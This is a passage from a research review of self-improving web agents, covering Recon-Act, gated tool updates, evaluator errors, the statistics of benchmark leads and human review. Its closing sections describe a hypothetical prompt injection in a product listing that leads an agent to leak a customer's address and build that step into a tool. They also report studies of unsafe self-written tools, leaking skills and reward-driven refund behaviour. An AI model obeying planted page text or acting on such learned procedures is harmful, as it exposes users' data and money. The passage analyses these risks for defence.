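|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Harness | Command line, software repair, simulated apps | None | Not measured |
| HarnessBank | Coding, mathematics, office work, simulated apps, web research | Web research | 5.1 to 15.4 points |
| GUI-HARVEST | Desktop programs | Some browser tasks | 1.5 to 10.2 points |
| RRSI | Coding, office work, engineering design | None | 1.8 to 4.7 points |

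None of the four systems was tested on WebArena or VisualWebArena. HarnessBank's web result is a rise from 16.9% to 30.8% on BrowseComp+, which tests finding answers rather than operating a site's controls. The evidence for using these acceptance tests on browser tools therefore comes mostly from other kinds of tasks. The principle should still apply to browser tools, but websites retain changes between runs, so a fair comparison requires resetting the site before each attempt.

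### How much does the gate itself add?

*Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong, 2026) compares updates with and without a gate. Its system, RSEA, gives an agent a written strategy, a list of skills and a set of procedures, and a model rewrites all three after each round. With the gate, a rewrite can become the working version if the validation score doesn't fall, but it can become the final version only if it scores higher than every earlier version. RSEA changes text and writes no tools, but code could go through the same gate.

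On simulated household tasks, a version of the agent chosen without separate validation tasks scored 100% on the tasks used to choose it and 66.7% on the test. Nguyen and colleagues describe this 33-point drop as severe overfitting, and it shows how misleading a perfect training score can be. But the gated version, which was chosen using separate validation tasks, scored 67.3% on the test, only 0.6 points higher. The original agent scored 63.6%.

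The test on WebShop, the simulated shopping site, is closer to a web agent's work. Every rewrite lowered the validation score, so the gate rejected them all and the agent ran unchanged. It scored 0.437, compared with 0.429 for the original agent, and since the two are identical, the difference can only be noise. Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method that updates its notes during use and has no gate, scored 0.136.

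Nguyen and colleagues present that collapse as the danger of updating without a gate. But the two methods also differ in other ways, and Agent Workflow Memory, which has no gate either, had the best score at 0.460. A gate seems most useful for protecting against bad updates.

Shah and Kathrotia found that a harness built through gated edits used fewer tokens than one rewritten whole without a gate. On 40 new software-repair tasks, the gated harness solved 16 and used about 47,000 tokens per task, while the ungated one solved 17 and used 452,000. The gate had rejected a higher limit on turns because the validation score fell and token use exceeded a cap. When a stronger model used the same two harnesses, it solved 15 tasks with the gated one and 12 with the other. The gate may not explain all of these differences, because the gated search also edited one part of the harness at a time and used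 about four times as many runs.

HarnessBank's significance test mainly saved effort. Removing it left the final score on command-line tasks unchanged but let two useless edits into the collection, including one whose code had never run. Without the test, the search still appeared to be making progress when it reached its limit of 20 rounds, whereas with the test it stopped after ten.

A gate with few validation tasks sometimes accepts bad changes and sometimes rejects good ones. *Self-Evolving Beyond Human-Crafted Experience for EDA Scripting* (2026) studies an agent that writes scripts for chip-design software. Its gate, which used 20 validation tasks, correctly rejected a third round of edits: the rejected version averaged 75.5% on the test tasks, compared with 80.0% for the version before it. In *Trace Evolution Bench* (2026), however, an unchanged agent's score on 20 validation tasks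 fell from 55% to 30% between two passes. A gate that relied on such scores could reject a harmless edit because of variation between runs.

### When the evaluator is wrong

The repeated attempts and every later check depend on the evaluator's verdict. Programs that compare an answer with a reference are consistent but often too strict. In *AgentRewardBench* (2025), experts labelled over 1,300 web trajectories, and rule-based checks rejected many runs that the experts considered valid. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that 15.3% of the failure verdicts audited on five benchmarks were wrong because of a faulty evaluator or a broken task. On WebArena, answer matching wrongly rejected 21.7% of the audited runs.

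Some runs fail because the task itself is faulty. *WebChoreArena* (2025) reviewed 229 WebArena tasks and found wrong or ambiguous annotations in 75 and evaluation problems in another 59. One common problem was that the evaluation required an exact match when the instructions hadn't told the agent to return only the answer. *WebChoreArena* estimates that such faults would cap scores at around 80%, however good the agent is.

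A task that the evaluator always rejects has little effect on the comparison of old and new versions, because it is neither gained nor lost. A tool that reformats the agent's answers is a bigger problem, because it can gain exact-match tasks without making the answers more useful. Checks for required words can be too lenient, because an answer that lists every lamp will include the right one. WebArena has 176 tasks with checks for required words and 45 with exact matches, according to *Surfer 2* (2025).

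Surfer 2, a paper on a computer-use agent, replaced both kinds of matching with a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges and corrected the labels of 71 tasks. If each judge were right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 94% of the time. Five copies of one model probably make many of the same mistakes, so the real benefit is likely to be smaller.

Judges can also be inconsistent. *Veritas* (2026) reports that the model judge of MCP-Atlas, a benchmark outside the browser, changed its verdict on identical input for 72 of 500 tasks and rejected a correct paraphrase for 47. In an acceptance test, such errors can hide a tool's real effect. If a judge is wrong at random 10% of the time, about 14 of 80 tasks will seem to change between two runs with identical outcomes.

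Checking programs can also be wrong. For Agents' Last Exam, another benchmark in the *Veritas* audit, the official checking programs accepted a wrong result or rejected a correct one on 27 of 82 tasks.

A judge's accuracy also depends on its input. AgentRewardBench compared 12 model judges and found that simpler inputs could make them agree more closely with experts than earlier designs did. But removing screenshots can make judges less accurate. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, one model judge found 14 wrongly rejected runs with screenshots and 8 without them, and another found 10 with them and 6 without.

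WebArena-Verified, the audited release of WebArena, goes back to using fixed programs to evaluate agents, but these programs use more evidence. According to Kim and colleagues, the evaluator checks both the agent's final response and its recorded interactions with the site. If an agent is asked to change a listing's price, for example, a record of what it submitted is better evidence than its report that it finished.

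Gan and colleagues set a similar order of evidence for correcting WebArena-Lite verdicts by hand. Reviewers looked first at the state of the site and records specific to the task, then at screenshots from before and after each action, then at whether the browser had executed the action. They then looked at the agent's answer and, last, at its notes. They never changed a failure to a success based on a claim that appeared only in the notes.

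The same order would suit an acceptance test. A program would check the site's state where that is enough to show whether the tool worked, and a judge would examine screenshots where it isn't. The agent must not be able to edit the evaluator or its records.

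## Measuring whether the agent improves

Acceptance tests don't show how much the whole agent has improved, because its score can also rise from a stronger base model, a better page reader or a lucky run. Recon-Act's 2025 record shows how hard it is to separate these causes.

### Recon-Act's result

In tests by He and colleagues, Recon-Act completed 36.48% of VisualWebArena's 910 tasks. The previous best system, ExAct, had completed 33.74% by combining a tree search over possible actions with debate among several agents. The last column below converts the percentages into numbers of tasks.

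| Site | Tasks | ExAct (GPT-4o) | Recon-Act (GPT-5-Chat) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifieds | 234 | 41.0% | 39.3% | −4 tasks |
| Forum | 210 | 28.7% | 27.1% | −3 tasks |
| Shop | 466 | 32.3% | 39.3% | +32 tasks |
| All | 910 | 33.7% | 36.5% | +25 tasks |

The entire lead comes from the shop, which has about half the tasks. If each site counted equally, the lead would shrink from 2.7 points to 1.2.

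The tools may well have helped on the shop. Recon-Act has only three tools for it, but they sort by price, open a category and find a product from its picture, all of which shoppers often need to do. SCAFFOLD, by a different He and colleagues, also had its largest VisualWebArena gain on the shop, 19.8 points, compared with 11.5 on the forum and 9.5 on the classifieds site.

The tools were learned from little training data, fewer than ten tasks per site and at most 27 in total. They may account for the lead, but the base model had also changed.

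### The missing baseline

ExAct used GPT-4o, and Recon-Act used the newer GPT-5-Chat. To measure what the tools added, He and colleagues needed to run GPT-5-Chat in the same harness with an empty toolset, but they report no such run. They also report no ablation, such as removing the shop's tools or using only Hint tools, and they don't say how often the agent called each tool.

A change of base model can easily produce a difference as large as Recon-Act's lead over ExAct. The Recon-Act paper's comparison table includes two simple agents that received the same inputs, a captioned screenshot with numbered elements. The one with Google's Gemini Pro completed 5.71% of the tasks and the one with GPT-4V completed 16.37%, a gap about four times the size of Recon-Act's lead.

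The closest substitute for the missing baseline comes from Lou and colleagues, who ran GPT-5 without learned tools in three harnesses. It averaged 52.8% on VisualWebArena in WALT's harness, 37.9% in SkillWeaver's and 32.0% in Hybrid-Agent's, where the test covered only the shop and the forum. These averages give each site equal weight, and on that basis Recon-Act scored 35.2%. In SkillWeaver's harness, GPT-5 without tools did better than Recon-Act on every site:

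| | Classifieds | Forum | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recon-Act, GPT-5-Chat with tools | 39.3% | 27.1% | 39.3% |
| SkillWeaver's harness, GPT-5 without tools | 41.4% | 31.0% | 41.2% |

Recon-Act's tools may still have helped GPT-5-Chat, since GPT-5 and GPT-5-Chat are different models and the harnesses also differ. But Recon-Act's overall score is no higher than one might expect from a model of that generation without learned tools.

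### How certain is a 2.74-point lead?

Suppose the 910 tasks are a random sample of tasks of this kind, and treat the two systems' results as independent. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3648 \times 0.6352 + 0.3374 \times 0.6626}{910}} \approx 0.0224$$

or 2.24 percentage points. The lead is therefore about 1.2 standard errors. Two equally good systems would differ by at least this much, in one direction or the other, about 22% of the time. The 95% interval for the true difference runs from −1.6 to 7.1 points.

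This calculation may be too pessimistic, because both systems attempted the same tasks and probably found many of the same ones easy. A better test uses only the $D$ tasks that exactly one system solved. Recon-Act solved 25 more tasks overall, so its lead is about $25/\sqrt{D}$ standard errors. If the two systems' results were independent, $D$ would be about 415 and the answer would be the same as before. The lead would pass the usual threshold of 1.96 only if $D$ were 162 or less. Anyone with both systems' verdicts for each task could count $D$ in minutes.

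The calculation may also be too optimistic. Tasks from the same template tend to succeed or fail together, so 910 tasks contain less information than 910 independent trials. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues warn in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) that intervals can be far too narrow if they ignore this. If the tasks came in groups of three with a within-group correlation of 0.5, the variance would double and Recon-Act's lead would fall to about 0.9 standard errors.

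The shop's gain of 7.0 points, or 2.2 standard errors, looks stronger. But it is the largest of three sites' gains, and the largest of three is more likely to be this big by chance than the gain on a single site chosen in advance.

### Training with the test in mind

Recon-Act's training tasks were guided by the benchmark, VisualWebArena, and could give the agent an advantage even if none were copied from the test set. VisualWebArena's tasks involve finding the cheapest item of some kind or matching products and posts to pictures, and Recon-Act has tools for both.

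Recon-Act trained and tested its system on the same three sites, so the experiment can't support the abstract's claim that the system substantially improves adaptability to unseen websites. Recon-Act more accurately states in its limitations section that the reconnaissance module works only on a fixed set of sites and has not yet generalised to a wider range. At most, the result shows that tools help on sites their makers prepared for. That would still be useful to a company whose agents use the same few sites every day.

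### Repeating the whole learning process

Most studies of self-improving agents let the agent learn once and report one score. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues at Salesforce (2026) repeated the learning with AWM and ReasoningBank, which both store written memories rather than tool code.

In each run, the agent worked through a benchmark's tasks in sequence. After every task, a model wrote new memories from the trajectory and the evaluator's verdict, and the agent could use them on later tasks. GPT-5-mini acted as both the agent and the memory writer. Ye and colleagues ran each setting three times on WebArena, VisualWebArena and SCUBA, a set of 267 tasks in customer-management software. On the first two benchmarks they also tried two random task orders:

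| Benchmark and order | No memory | AWM | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, default | 54.8% | 54.1% | 56.3% |
| WebArena, shuffled | | 49.1%, 49.8% | 49.8%, 50.7% |
| VisualWebArena, default | 54.9% | 54.5% | 55.6% |
| VisualWebArena, shuffled | | 52.4%, 52.9% | 56.0%, 56.4% |
| SCUBA, default | 29.7% | 28.0% | 31.1% |

ReasoningBank's 1.5-point gain on WebArena could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). With three more runs of each version, the gain was 1.4 points (p = 0.07). Across shuffled task orders, ReasoningBank scored an average of 4.5 points lower than the agent without memory.

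Ye and colleagues suggest that the default order helps because it starts with easier tasks. In two of the three sequences they plotted, the agent without memory passed about 75% of the first tasks but fewer than 40% after task 150. An agent that meets the easy tasks first can collect sound memories before it needs them, but real users don't sort their requests by difficulty.

Shuffling could also lower scores because WebArena's sites retain changes from one task to the next. A task that edits a project may end up before one that asks about it, which could lower any agent's score. The study's tables give only one score for the agent without memory, not one for each order, so they can't rule this out unless the team reset the sites before every task. ReasoningBank's score on GitLab fell from 59.3% to about 46% in both shuffled orders. On the map, where tasks mostly involve looking things up,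 it went from 48.6% to 46.8% in one order and 51.7% in the other. Either changed sites or the loss of a curriculum could produce this pattern. On VisualWebArena, shuffling did not lower ReasoningBank's score.

### More memory, more variation

Memory also tended to make results vary more between runs. Ye and colleagues measured the standard deviation across three runs for both methods on 12 groups of tasks, giving 24 cases. With memory, it rose in 17 cases, by more than half in 11 of them. On GitLab, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 points with ReasoningBank. A lucky or unlucky result on an early task changes the memories, which change later results and the memories that come from them.

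Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and the two methods share the same 12 baselines. ReasoningBank accounts for 10 of the 17 increases. In further WebArena tests, ReasoningBank increased the variation in 7 of 12 cases with the open model GPT-OSS-120B but in only 5 of 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the extra variation depends on the model. Single runs are unreliable even without memory, as the 4.4-point gap shows.

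The repeated runs also help put Recon-Act's lead in context. On VisualWebArena, the agent without memory solved 66.3% of the tasks at least once in three attempts and 42.4% all three times. If $p$ is the chance of solving a given task, then averaged over all tasks

$$\overline{p(1-p)} = \frac{0.663 - 0.424}{3} \approx 0.080$$

This is the average variance of one attempt at a task. Over 910 tasks, it gives a standard deviation of about 0.9 points for one run's score and 1.3 points for the difference between two runs. If Recon-Act and ExAct vary as much as this agent does, a 2.74-point lead is about two standard errors. A rerun on the same 910 tasks would then probably also show a lead. There is less reason to expect a lead on new tasks, where the earlier figure of 1.2 applies.

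### How a wrong lesson spreads

WebArena's map site sometimes failed to load a driving route. In one task where this happened, the user asked whether Duquesne University is within an hour's drive of Pittsburgh Airport. The agent took the coordinates from the page's URL and calculated the straight-line distance with the haversine formula. It added 30% for bends in the road, estimated a driving time and answered yes. The evaluator checked for the word "yes", so the agent passed.

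The memory writer then recorded this straight-line estimate as a reliable fallback for finding routes, although it is a poor substitute for the site's route planner. The earlier the idea was stored in a run, the more often the agent retrieved and used it later. The map's loading problems and the model's choices both involve chance, so this happened much sooner in some runs than in others.

Other lessons recommended actions the agent couldn't take. The memory writer had no information that the agent could only use a browser, so it often suggested calling a site's API. It also suggested asking the user for confirmation, but no user was there to reply, so an agent that followed this advice could wait until it ran out of time.

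Failures produced misleading lessons too. In one task, the agent correctly reported that a customer had spent $0.00 on a certain day, but the evaluator marked this wrong because it did not match "0.00" to the expected answer, "0". The resulting memory was to check for other accounts and guest purchases. A human Analyst who trusted the evaluator might have requested a tool for finding those accounts.

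Ye and colleagues then gave the memory writer the evaluator's criteria, a record of which browser actions had failed, and instructions to avoid using APIs or asking for confirmation. In the first shuffled order, this raised ReasoningBank's WebArena score from 49.8% to 52.7%, still below the 54.8% scored without memory. Wrong lessons of these kinds therefore seem to explain only part of the loss.

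### Which of these findings apply to tools?

Results vary from run to run for any web agent, whatever it learns. Early luck probably also compounds in systems such as ASI, which learn during use.

Recon-Act is less sensitive to task order because its toolset is frozen before the test, so the order of the test tasks can't change what the agent has learned. The order of the training tasks might still matter, since each new tool has to fit in with the existing ones. Another Analyst, or the same one on another day, could also produce a different set of tools. Recon-Act reports only one toolset, so nobody knows how much the score would vary between toolsets.

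Wrong lessons would behave differently as code than as written memories. A tool that calls an API the site doesn't have would usually crash in its first test, but one that estimates driving times from straight-line distances would run without errors and return a plausible number every time. As a Decision tool, it could be worse than a written memory because the model couldn't overrule it. A person reviewing the code would probably notice the problem, but an automated Analyst might not.

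### A stronger agent leaves less to gain

In the Salesforce study, GPT-5-mini, a small and fairly cheap model, completed 54.9% of VisualWebArena tasks with no memory or learned tools. That is 18 points more than Recon-Act. As agents improve, they can already do many of the things a learning method could teach them.

In its original experiments, ReasoningBank raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 46.7% to 53.9% on 684 WebArena tasks. When Ye and colleagues tested it with the same model in a newer harness on all 812 tasks, the score rose only from 49.0% to 51.0%.

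Even a baseline's score depends heavily on details of the setup. Lou et al. and Ye et al. both ran GPT-5-mini in versions of WALT's harness without learned tools. On VisualWebArena's shop, one team measured 43.6% and the other 57.6%. A new method that added nothing could therefore appear to gain ten points or more if it were compared with the lower score.

### Scores in late 2026

The highest published scores now appear to be these:

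| Benchmark | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena | cotomi Act | 75.7% |
| WebArena | WebTactix | 74.3% |
| WebArena-Verified, single-site tasks | NorthCUA-Pro | 76.3% |
| VisualWebArena | PANDO | 58.3% |
| VisualWebArena | SGV | 54.0% |
| WebArena-Pro | GPT 6.1 Sol in Codex; Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 62.3% |

The WebArena scores are close enough that differences in scoring matter. People checked the automatic verdicts for *cotomi Act*. WebTactix leads Steel.dev's ranking, which doesn't include cotomi Act, but WebTactix's score leaves out 13 tasks and would fall to 73.2% if they counted as failures. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* gives NorthCUA-Pro's result on the audited version of the benchmark, excluding tasks that span several sites.

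On VisualWebArena, agents still score far below the 88.7% that people achieved. The PANDO and SGV scores come from *Visual Web Navigation on VWA-910*, a page on Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results. The same page lists what appears to be a simple GPT-5.2 agent with numbered screenshots at 38.4%, slightly above Recon-Act. In the *WebChallenger* comparison, an agent using an open model with 32 billion parameters scored 46.6%.

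Kerboua and colleagues found that the open-source harness OpenCode with Kimi 3.1 Pro reached 60.3% on WebArena-Pro, two points behind the leaders. With 300 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so the scores don't reliably rank the top three.

Some of the largest gains have come from redesigning the harness by hand. In one *cotomi Act* experiment, the harness began giving the model a written description of what had changed on the page, such as a new "Submit" button. With Google's open model Gemma 4 31B, this raised the success rate on 82 WebArena-Verified tasks from 40.6% to 53.3%. A study of learned tools therefore has to keep the rest of the harness the same.

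### A test that would isolate failure-derived tools

With the base model and harness fixed, four versions of the agent would separate the main explanations:

| Version | What the toolmaker receives | What the toolmaker produces |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Nothing | Nothing |
| Success tools | Successful runs | Code |
| Failure tools | The same successful runs, plus failed ones | Code |
| Failure notes | The same runs as for failure tools | Written advice |

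Comparing tools learned from failed runs with tools learned from successful runs measures what the failed runs add. Comparing tools from failed runs with notes from failed runs shows whether the remedy needs to be code. Comparing all three with the plain agent, which has neither tools nor notes, shows whether they help at all.

All four versions need the same computing budget, covering both learning and use. Lou and colleagues found that agents generally used more tokens when given tools, even when one call replaced several clicks. The plain agent should be able to use its budget for extra steps, as in the experiment by Hajimiri and colleagues.

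**New tasks.** The test tasks must come from templates that the toolmaker has never seen. D'Oro and colleagues wrote a script that replays a recorded success click by click without looking at the screen. It solved 71.1% of OSWorld, while the model that had made the recordings solved 70.6%. On a benchmark that always starts from the same state and responds in the same way, they prove that such a script's expected score equals the share of tasks the original agent solves at least once in $k$ attempts:

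$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

Here $p_i$ is the agent's chance of solving task $i$, and $k$ is the number of attempts the script can take a recording from. For the Salesforce agent on VisualWebArena, three attempts could in principle raise the score from 54.9% to 66.3%. A toolmaker could get this gain by writing a "tool" for each task that just repeats a run that happened to succeed. When D'Oro and colleagues varied the content, appearance and starting screen in their own benchmark, the replay script solved only 6.9% of the tasks.

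Testing whether the method works on a new site is more useful than testing a finished toolset there. A price sorter written for one shop's addresses can't be expected to work in another shop, so testing the finished toolset would mainly show whether it does harm on unfamiliar sites. To test the method, researchers could develop it on ten of WebArena-Pro's 20 sites and then freeze everything except the toolset. On each of the other ten, the toolmaker would get a few training tasks, write tools and then be tested on different tasks from that site.

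**Repeated learning.** Each version should learn several times, with the training tasks in a new random order each time. Running one finished toolset again and again can't show whether that toolset was lucky. If researchers make $L$ toolsets and test each one $R$ times, the standard error of the average score on a fixed set of tasks is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{toolset}}^2}{L} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{LR}}$$

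With 300 test tasks and an agent as variable as the one at Salesforce, $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is about 1.6 points. Suppose that scores also vary between toolsets with a standard deviation of 2 points. Testing one toolset ten times would then give a standard error of 2.1 points, while testing ten toolsets once each would give 0.8. If two versions were each tested with ten toolsets, the difference between them would have a standard error of about 1.2 points, small enough to detect a gain of 3 points most of the time.

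All versions of the agent, including the plain one, should attempt the test tasks in the same orders, with the sites reset before each task and the toolset frozen throughout the test. *WebChallenger* similarly restores the agent's memory to its original state between tasks, so that one result doesn't affect the next.

The analysis should compare versions task by task. *SKILL.nb*, a system that builds executable skills as it works, completed 53.7% of WebArena-Verified, 3.9 points more than the next-best method. Treating those scores as independent gives p ≈ 0.12, but the published value is 0.029, probably because the test paired the results by task. The analysis should also randomly sample templates as well as runs when estimating uncertainty. In simulations by D'Oro and colleagues, 95% confidence intervals contained the true score only 17% of the time when they accounted for variation between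 runs alone. Including variation between configurations and templates raised this to 95%.

Four versions, ten repetitions and 300 tasks make 12,000 attempts. With a small model such as GPT-5-mini, these would cost roughly $370, based on the Salesforce team's cost of about $25 for 812 WebArena tasks. The Analyst's work would cost far more, because someone would have to diagnose each site's failures ten times, ideally a different person each time.

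## Where people remain in the loop

People performed two of Recon-Act's five roles, Analyst and Tool Manager. He and colleagues present this as one stage of a plan with six levels, in which models take over the roles one by one:

| Level | Execution Agent | Master | Coder | Tool Manager | Analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2 | Model | Model | Person | Person | Person |
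| 3 | Model | Model | Model | Person | Person |
| 4 | Model | Model | Model | Model | Person |
| 5 | Model | Model | Model | Model | Model |
| 6 | One model does everything | – | – | – | – |

The published system was at Level 3, with people diagnosing the failures and naming and merging the tools. Its developers say they stopped there because the problem is difficult and models' reasoning is still limited. The obstacle for the Tool Manager is adding new branches without disturbing old ones. The obstacle for the Analyst is reasoning about pages, and the developers plan to collect examples of good analyses and train a model on them.

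Training data is another obstacle. Every training task needs a successful run, and He and colleagues concede that this makes the process resemble supervised training. They hope to get more successes by letting the model explore sites at random, but elsewhere in the paper they reject random exploration because it produces too much redundant data.

A system could reach Level 5 while people still wrote the training tasks, supplied the successful runs and fixed the format of the code, because none of the five roles includes this work.

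### Is Recon-Act self-evolving?

GPT-5-Chat wrote the code and used the tools, but people decided what to build. The abstract mentions "limited human-in-the-loop intervention", but He and colleagues don't report how many hours it took. The toolset stops changing when training ends.

The term "self-evolving" fits the design better than the experiment, which used a human Analyst. Each role has defined inputs and outputs, so a model could replace the Analyst with no other changes. Comparing the two versions would show how much of the score depended on human insight, but the paper reports no run with a model as Analyst. In later systems such as ReCreate and Agent S4, a model reads the runs and chooses the fix, though Huo and colleagues describe models' accuracy at finding the failing step in long runs as modest.

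### Where a person can step in

Even a fully automated loop leaves several points where a person could intervene:

| Point | Main cost | What a person can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing tasks | Time, and knowledge of what users want | Failures too rare or trivial to be worth a tool |
| Supplying a successful run | One demonstration per task | Tasks the agent can't solve by retrying |
| Confirming the diagnosis | Close reading of a long run | Wrong causes, broken sites, wrong verdicts |
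| Reviewing the code | Minutes for a sorter, longer for a merge | Hard-coded answers, unsafe handling of inputs |
| Approving the release | A delay until someone is free | Tools that work but shouldn't act for a user |
| Rolling back | Saved versions and regular monitoring | Harm that every earlier check missed |

Experts spent 27 minutes per run on Who&When, which suggests that confirming a diagnosis is slow. But if nobody catches a wrong diagnosis, it leads to a wrong tool, a round of browser tests and a code review, so half an hour at this stage can save more time later.

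Rolling back takes seconds if someone has saved the old toolset. However, it doesn't retract a forum post or cancel an order.

### Hints that become training data

A person's explanation is worth more if it applies to many runs. Alakuijala, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Memento No More*, had people write hints for an agent built on Llama 3, then trained the model until it no longer needed to see them. Two copies of the model take part. The teacher has the hint $h$ in its prompt, and the student doesn't. Training adjusts the student's weights $\theta'$ to make this quantity small:

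$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\theta}(a \mid s, h)\ \|\ \pi_{\theta'}(a \mid s)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the task and everything that has happened so far, $a$ is the next action, and KL measures how much the student's probabilities differ from the teacher's. When KL is near zero, the student acts as if it had been given the hint.

The first round's hints explain the tools and general good practice. In later rounds, people read the trained agent's failed runs, describe each type of mistake and write a hint to correct it. A script or a model then finds other steps with the same mistake, and the teacher retries those steps with the hint. In one task, the agent had to list the institutions behind a research paper and included duplicates. The hint was to remove them, and the teacher then collected the names in a Python set, which can't contain the same name twice.

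After three rounds, the agent gave fewer wrong answers on ToolQA, a test of looking things up with tools, than an agent with all the hints in its prompt. It even beat agents given only the hints for the right kind of task. But every question template appeared in both the training and the test tasks, so the result is little evidence of how well the agent would handle new kinds of questions.

In this method, people explain each type of mistake once, and software finds the other cases. The same division of labour would suit toolmaking, even though learning new tools doesn't change the model's weights as this method does. Alakuijala and colleagues chose human hints over a model's critique of its own runs because a model often can't spot its own mistakes.

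People's feedback can also teach an agent the wrong thing. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 rounds of conversation between users and a customer-service agent that remembered earlier ratings. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It began to associate refunds with good ratings, and its previously stable behaviour on the test questions suddenly became much less safe. The users were simulated, but a real customer might well have given the same rating.

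### How companies divide the work

Warp, which makes software for programmers, uses an agent to label incoming bug reports and feature requests. Lloyd explains in *How to build a self-improvement loop for your Skills* that a person who disagrees with a label changes it and explains why in a comment. Once a day, a second agent reads these corrections and drafts a change to the first agent's instructions. The change takes effect only after someone merges it.

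The second agent has little freedom. Warp's documentation instructs it to edit one file, write principles instead of narrow rules, and submit the change for human review. According to unofficial notes on a Warp talk, published on jc-aiwiki, a similar daily review takes about 60 seconds because each change is only a few lines of English. Anthropic's *How Warp builds self-improving agents on Claude* advises companies to use automatic checks against known correct outputs where such outputs exist, and otherwise to accept feedback only from subject experts. The refund experiment illustrates why limiting feedback to experts can matter.

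Reviews can take days. Sechdeva reports in *Closing the Loop* that the first proposed change to a skill at Salesforce took three days to merge and drew 18 comments on structure and conventions. The next contributor ran into the same problems because the reviewer's advice had improved only that one change. Sechdeva's team fed such lessons back into the system, which had nothing left to fix after six cycles.

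People at the publishing company Inkitt review and approve each of its coding agent's changes before it is final. InfoQ's *Inkitt Builds a One-Shot PR Creator with Resumable Agent Orchestration* (2026) describes the agent, which makes small, low-risk code changes in short-lived containers, with restricted permissions and a limit on retries. Microsoft recommends putting regression tests and a release pipeline between an automatic optimizer and customers.

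Replit has gone further with its coding agent, which builds apps for users. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, says in CEOInterviews' *Amjad Masad on self-improving AI* that an internal agent reads users' sessions every night, looks for errors and signs of dissatisfaction, and drafts changes to the coding agent's prompt. These changes go live as an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others get the old one. "That's autonomous now," Masad says. Such a test can detect a bad change only after some users have experienced it.

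Replit has also automated repairs to its customers' apps. *Replit Monitoring Agent* (Cortright, 2026) describes an agent that investigates an outage, fixes the app, validates the fix and deploys it before the owner gets a report.

These are mostly the companies' own accounts, and they concern written instructions or ordinary code rather than browser tools, so they are better evidence of what companies do than of what works.

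### Why generated tools need review

A short change to an agent's instructions is easier to check than code that acts in a user's account. No model reviews a Decision tool's action before the browser executes it, so a faulty tool could cast votes or spend money in the user's name.

Strangers also write much of what a web agent reads. Suppose a seller in the lamp shop adds a line to a product description telling automated shoppers to confirm the price by sending the customer's address to another website. An agent might do this and still put the right lamp in the cart. A model that writes tools based on successful runs could then treat sending the address as part of the procedure and include it in a tool. The tool would send out the address on every purchase, including those from other sellers.

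The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists this kind of hidden danger as one of three ways a toolset can become less safe. The second is that selection can eliminate safety tools. A tool that asks the user to confirm each order adds a step and may leave a task unfinished, so an acceptance test that only counts completed tasks would tend to reject it. The third is that tools that are harmless alone can do harm when combined, such as one that reads a customer's order history and another that posts text to a public forum.

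### How often self-made tools are unsafe

Shao and colleagues tested eight models on 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was an ordinary request for which the agent could write a tool, such as one that unpacks an archive. In the second task, a flaw in that tool could cause harm. For example, the new archive might contain a file path that led outside the chosen folder, so that careless unpacking would overwrite a system file. The agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks on average, with a range of 56% to 76% across models.

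The tool was vulnerable in an average of 34.5% of cases. In another 31.0%, the tool was sound but the agent used it without a necessary check. A reviewer who read only the code would miss almost half of the unsafe runs. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool to find personal details such as names and phone numbers in customer data. It later used the tool on medical records and left in ages and postcodes, which can also identify a patient.

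These rates don't apply to everyday tools, because Shao and colleagues built each case around a known type of vulnerability. With 25 cases, each model's rate also has a margin of error of almost 20 percentage points. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was also one of the eight models and had the lowest unsafe rate.

Tools meant to protect an agent can themselves be flawed. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) reports that, on average, over 20% of the first versions of such tools written by DeepSeek or GPT-4o had vulnerabilities. For internet-connected devices, half of GPT-4o's tools had one. A language model also judged which tools were vulnerable, so some of the reported flaws may not be real and it may have missed others.

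Models can review code, but they may need explicit instructions to look for danger. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in 371 copies of eight popular software projects, then gave them to agents to turn into tools. The most cautious model refused 7.3% of them. When told to assess safety first, it refused 69.0% but still let almost a third through.

### Unsafe lessons in later sessions

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) follows unsafe procedures from the task where an agent learned them to later, harmless tasks. In one example, a user asks a coding agent to add a script that sends private configuration files to a team's server, and to save this as the standard practice. Much later, someone asks only for the standard scripts in a new project. The agent follows the saved skill and sends out that person's files. Without the skill, it handles the same request safely.

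Each of Mao and colleagues' 25 test sequences alternates malicious tasks with related harmless ones. The system then erases everything except the skills and gives the agent three new harmless tasks in a new session. The researchers tested 21 combinations of agent and learning method. All 21 wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session, and 15 caused harm there. When harmless tasks replaced the malicious ones, the average rate of harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%.

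Testing only for usefulness could easily miss this problem. Learning raised the success rate on harmless tasks in 15 of the combinations, but it also made the agent complete more of the malicious tasks in 17 combinations.

In SafeEvolve, a safeguard by Mao and colleagues, one model reads each new skill and marks risky passages. A second model can delete or narrow those passages but can't add text, which limits the damage it could do. If a later task ends in harm, the system counts it against every skill the agent had retrieved, and it retires skills whose count gets too high. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, also tries each repaired skill on a few harmless tasks before accepting it.

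They compared these safeguards on an agent called OpenClaw. The table combines two learning methods, for a total of 150 tasks in the new session:

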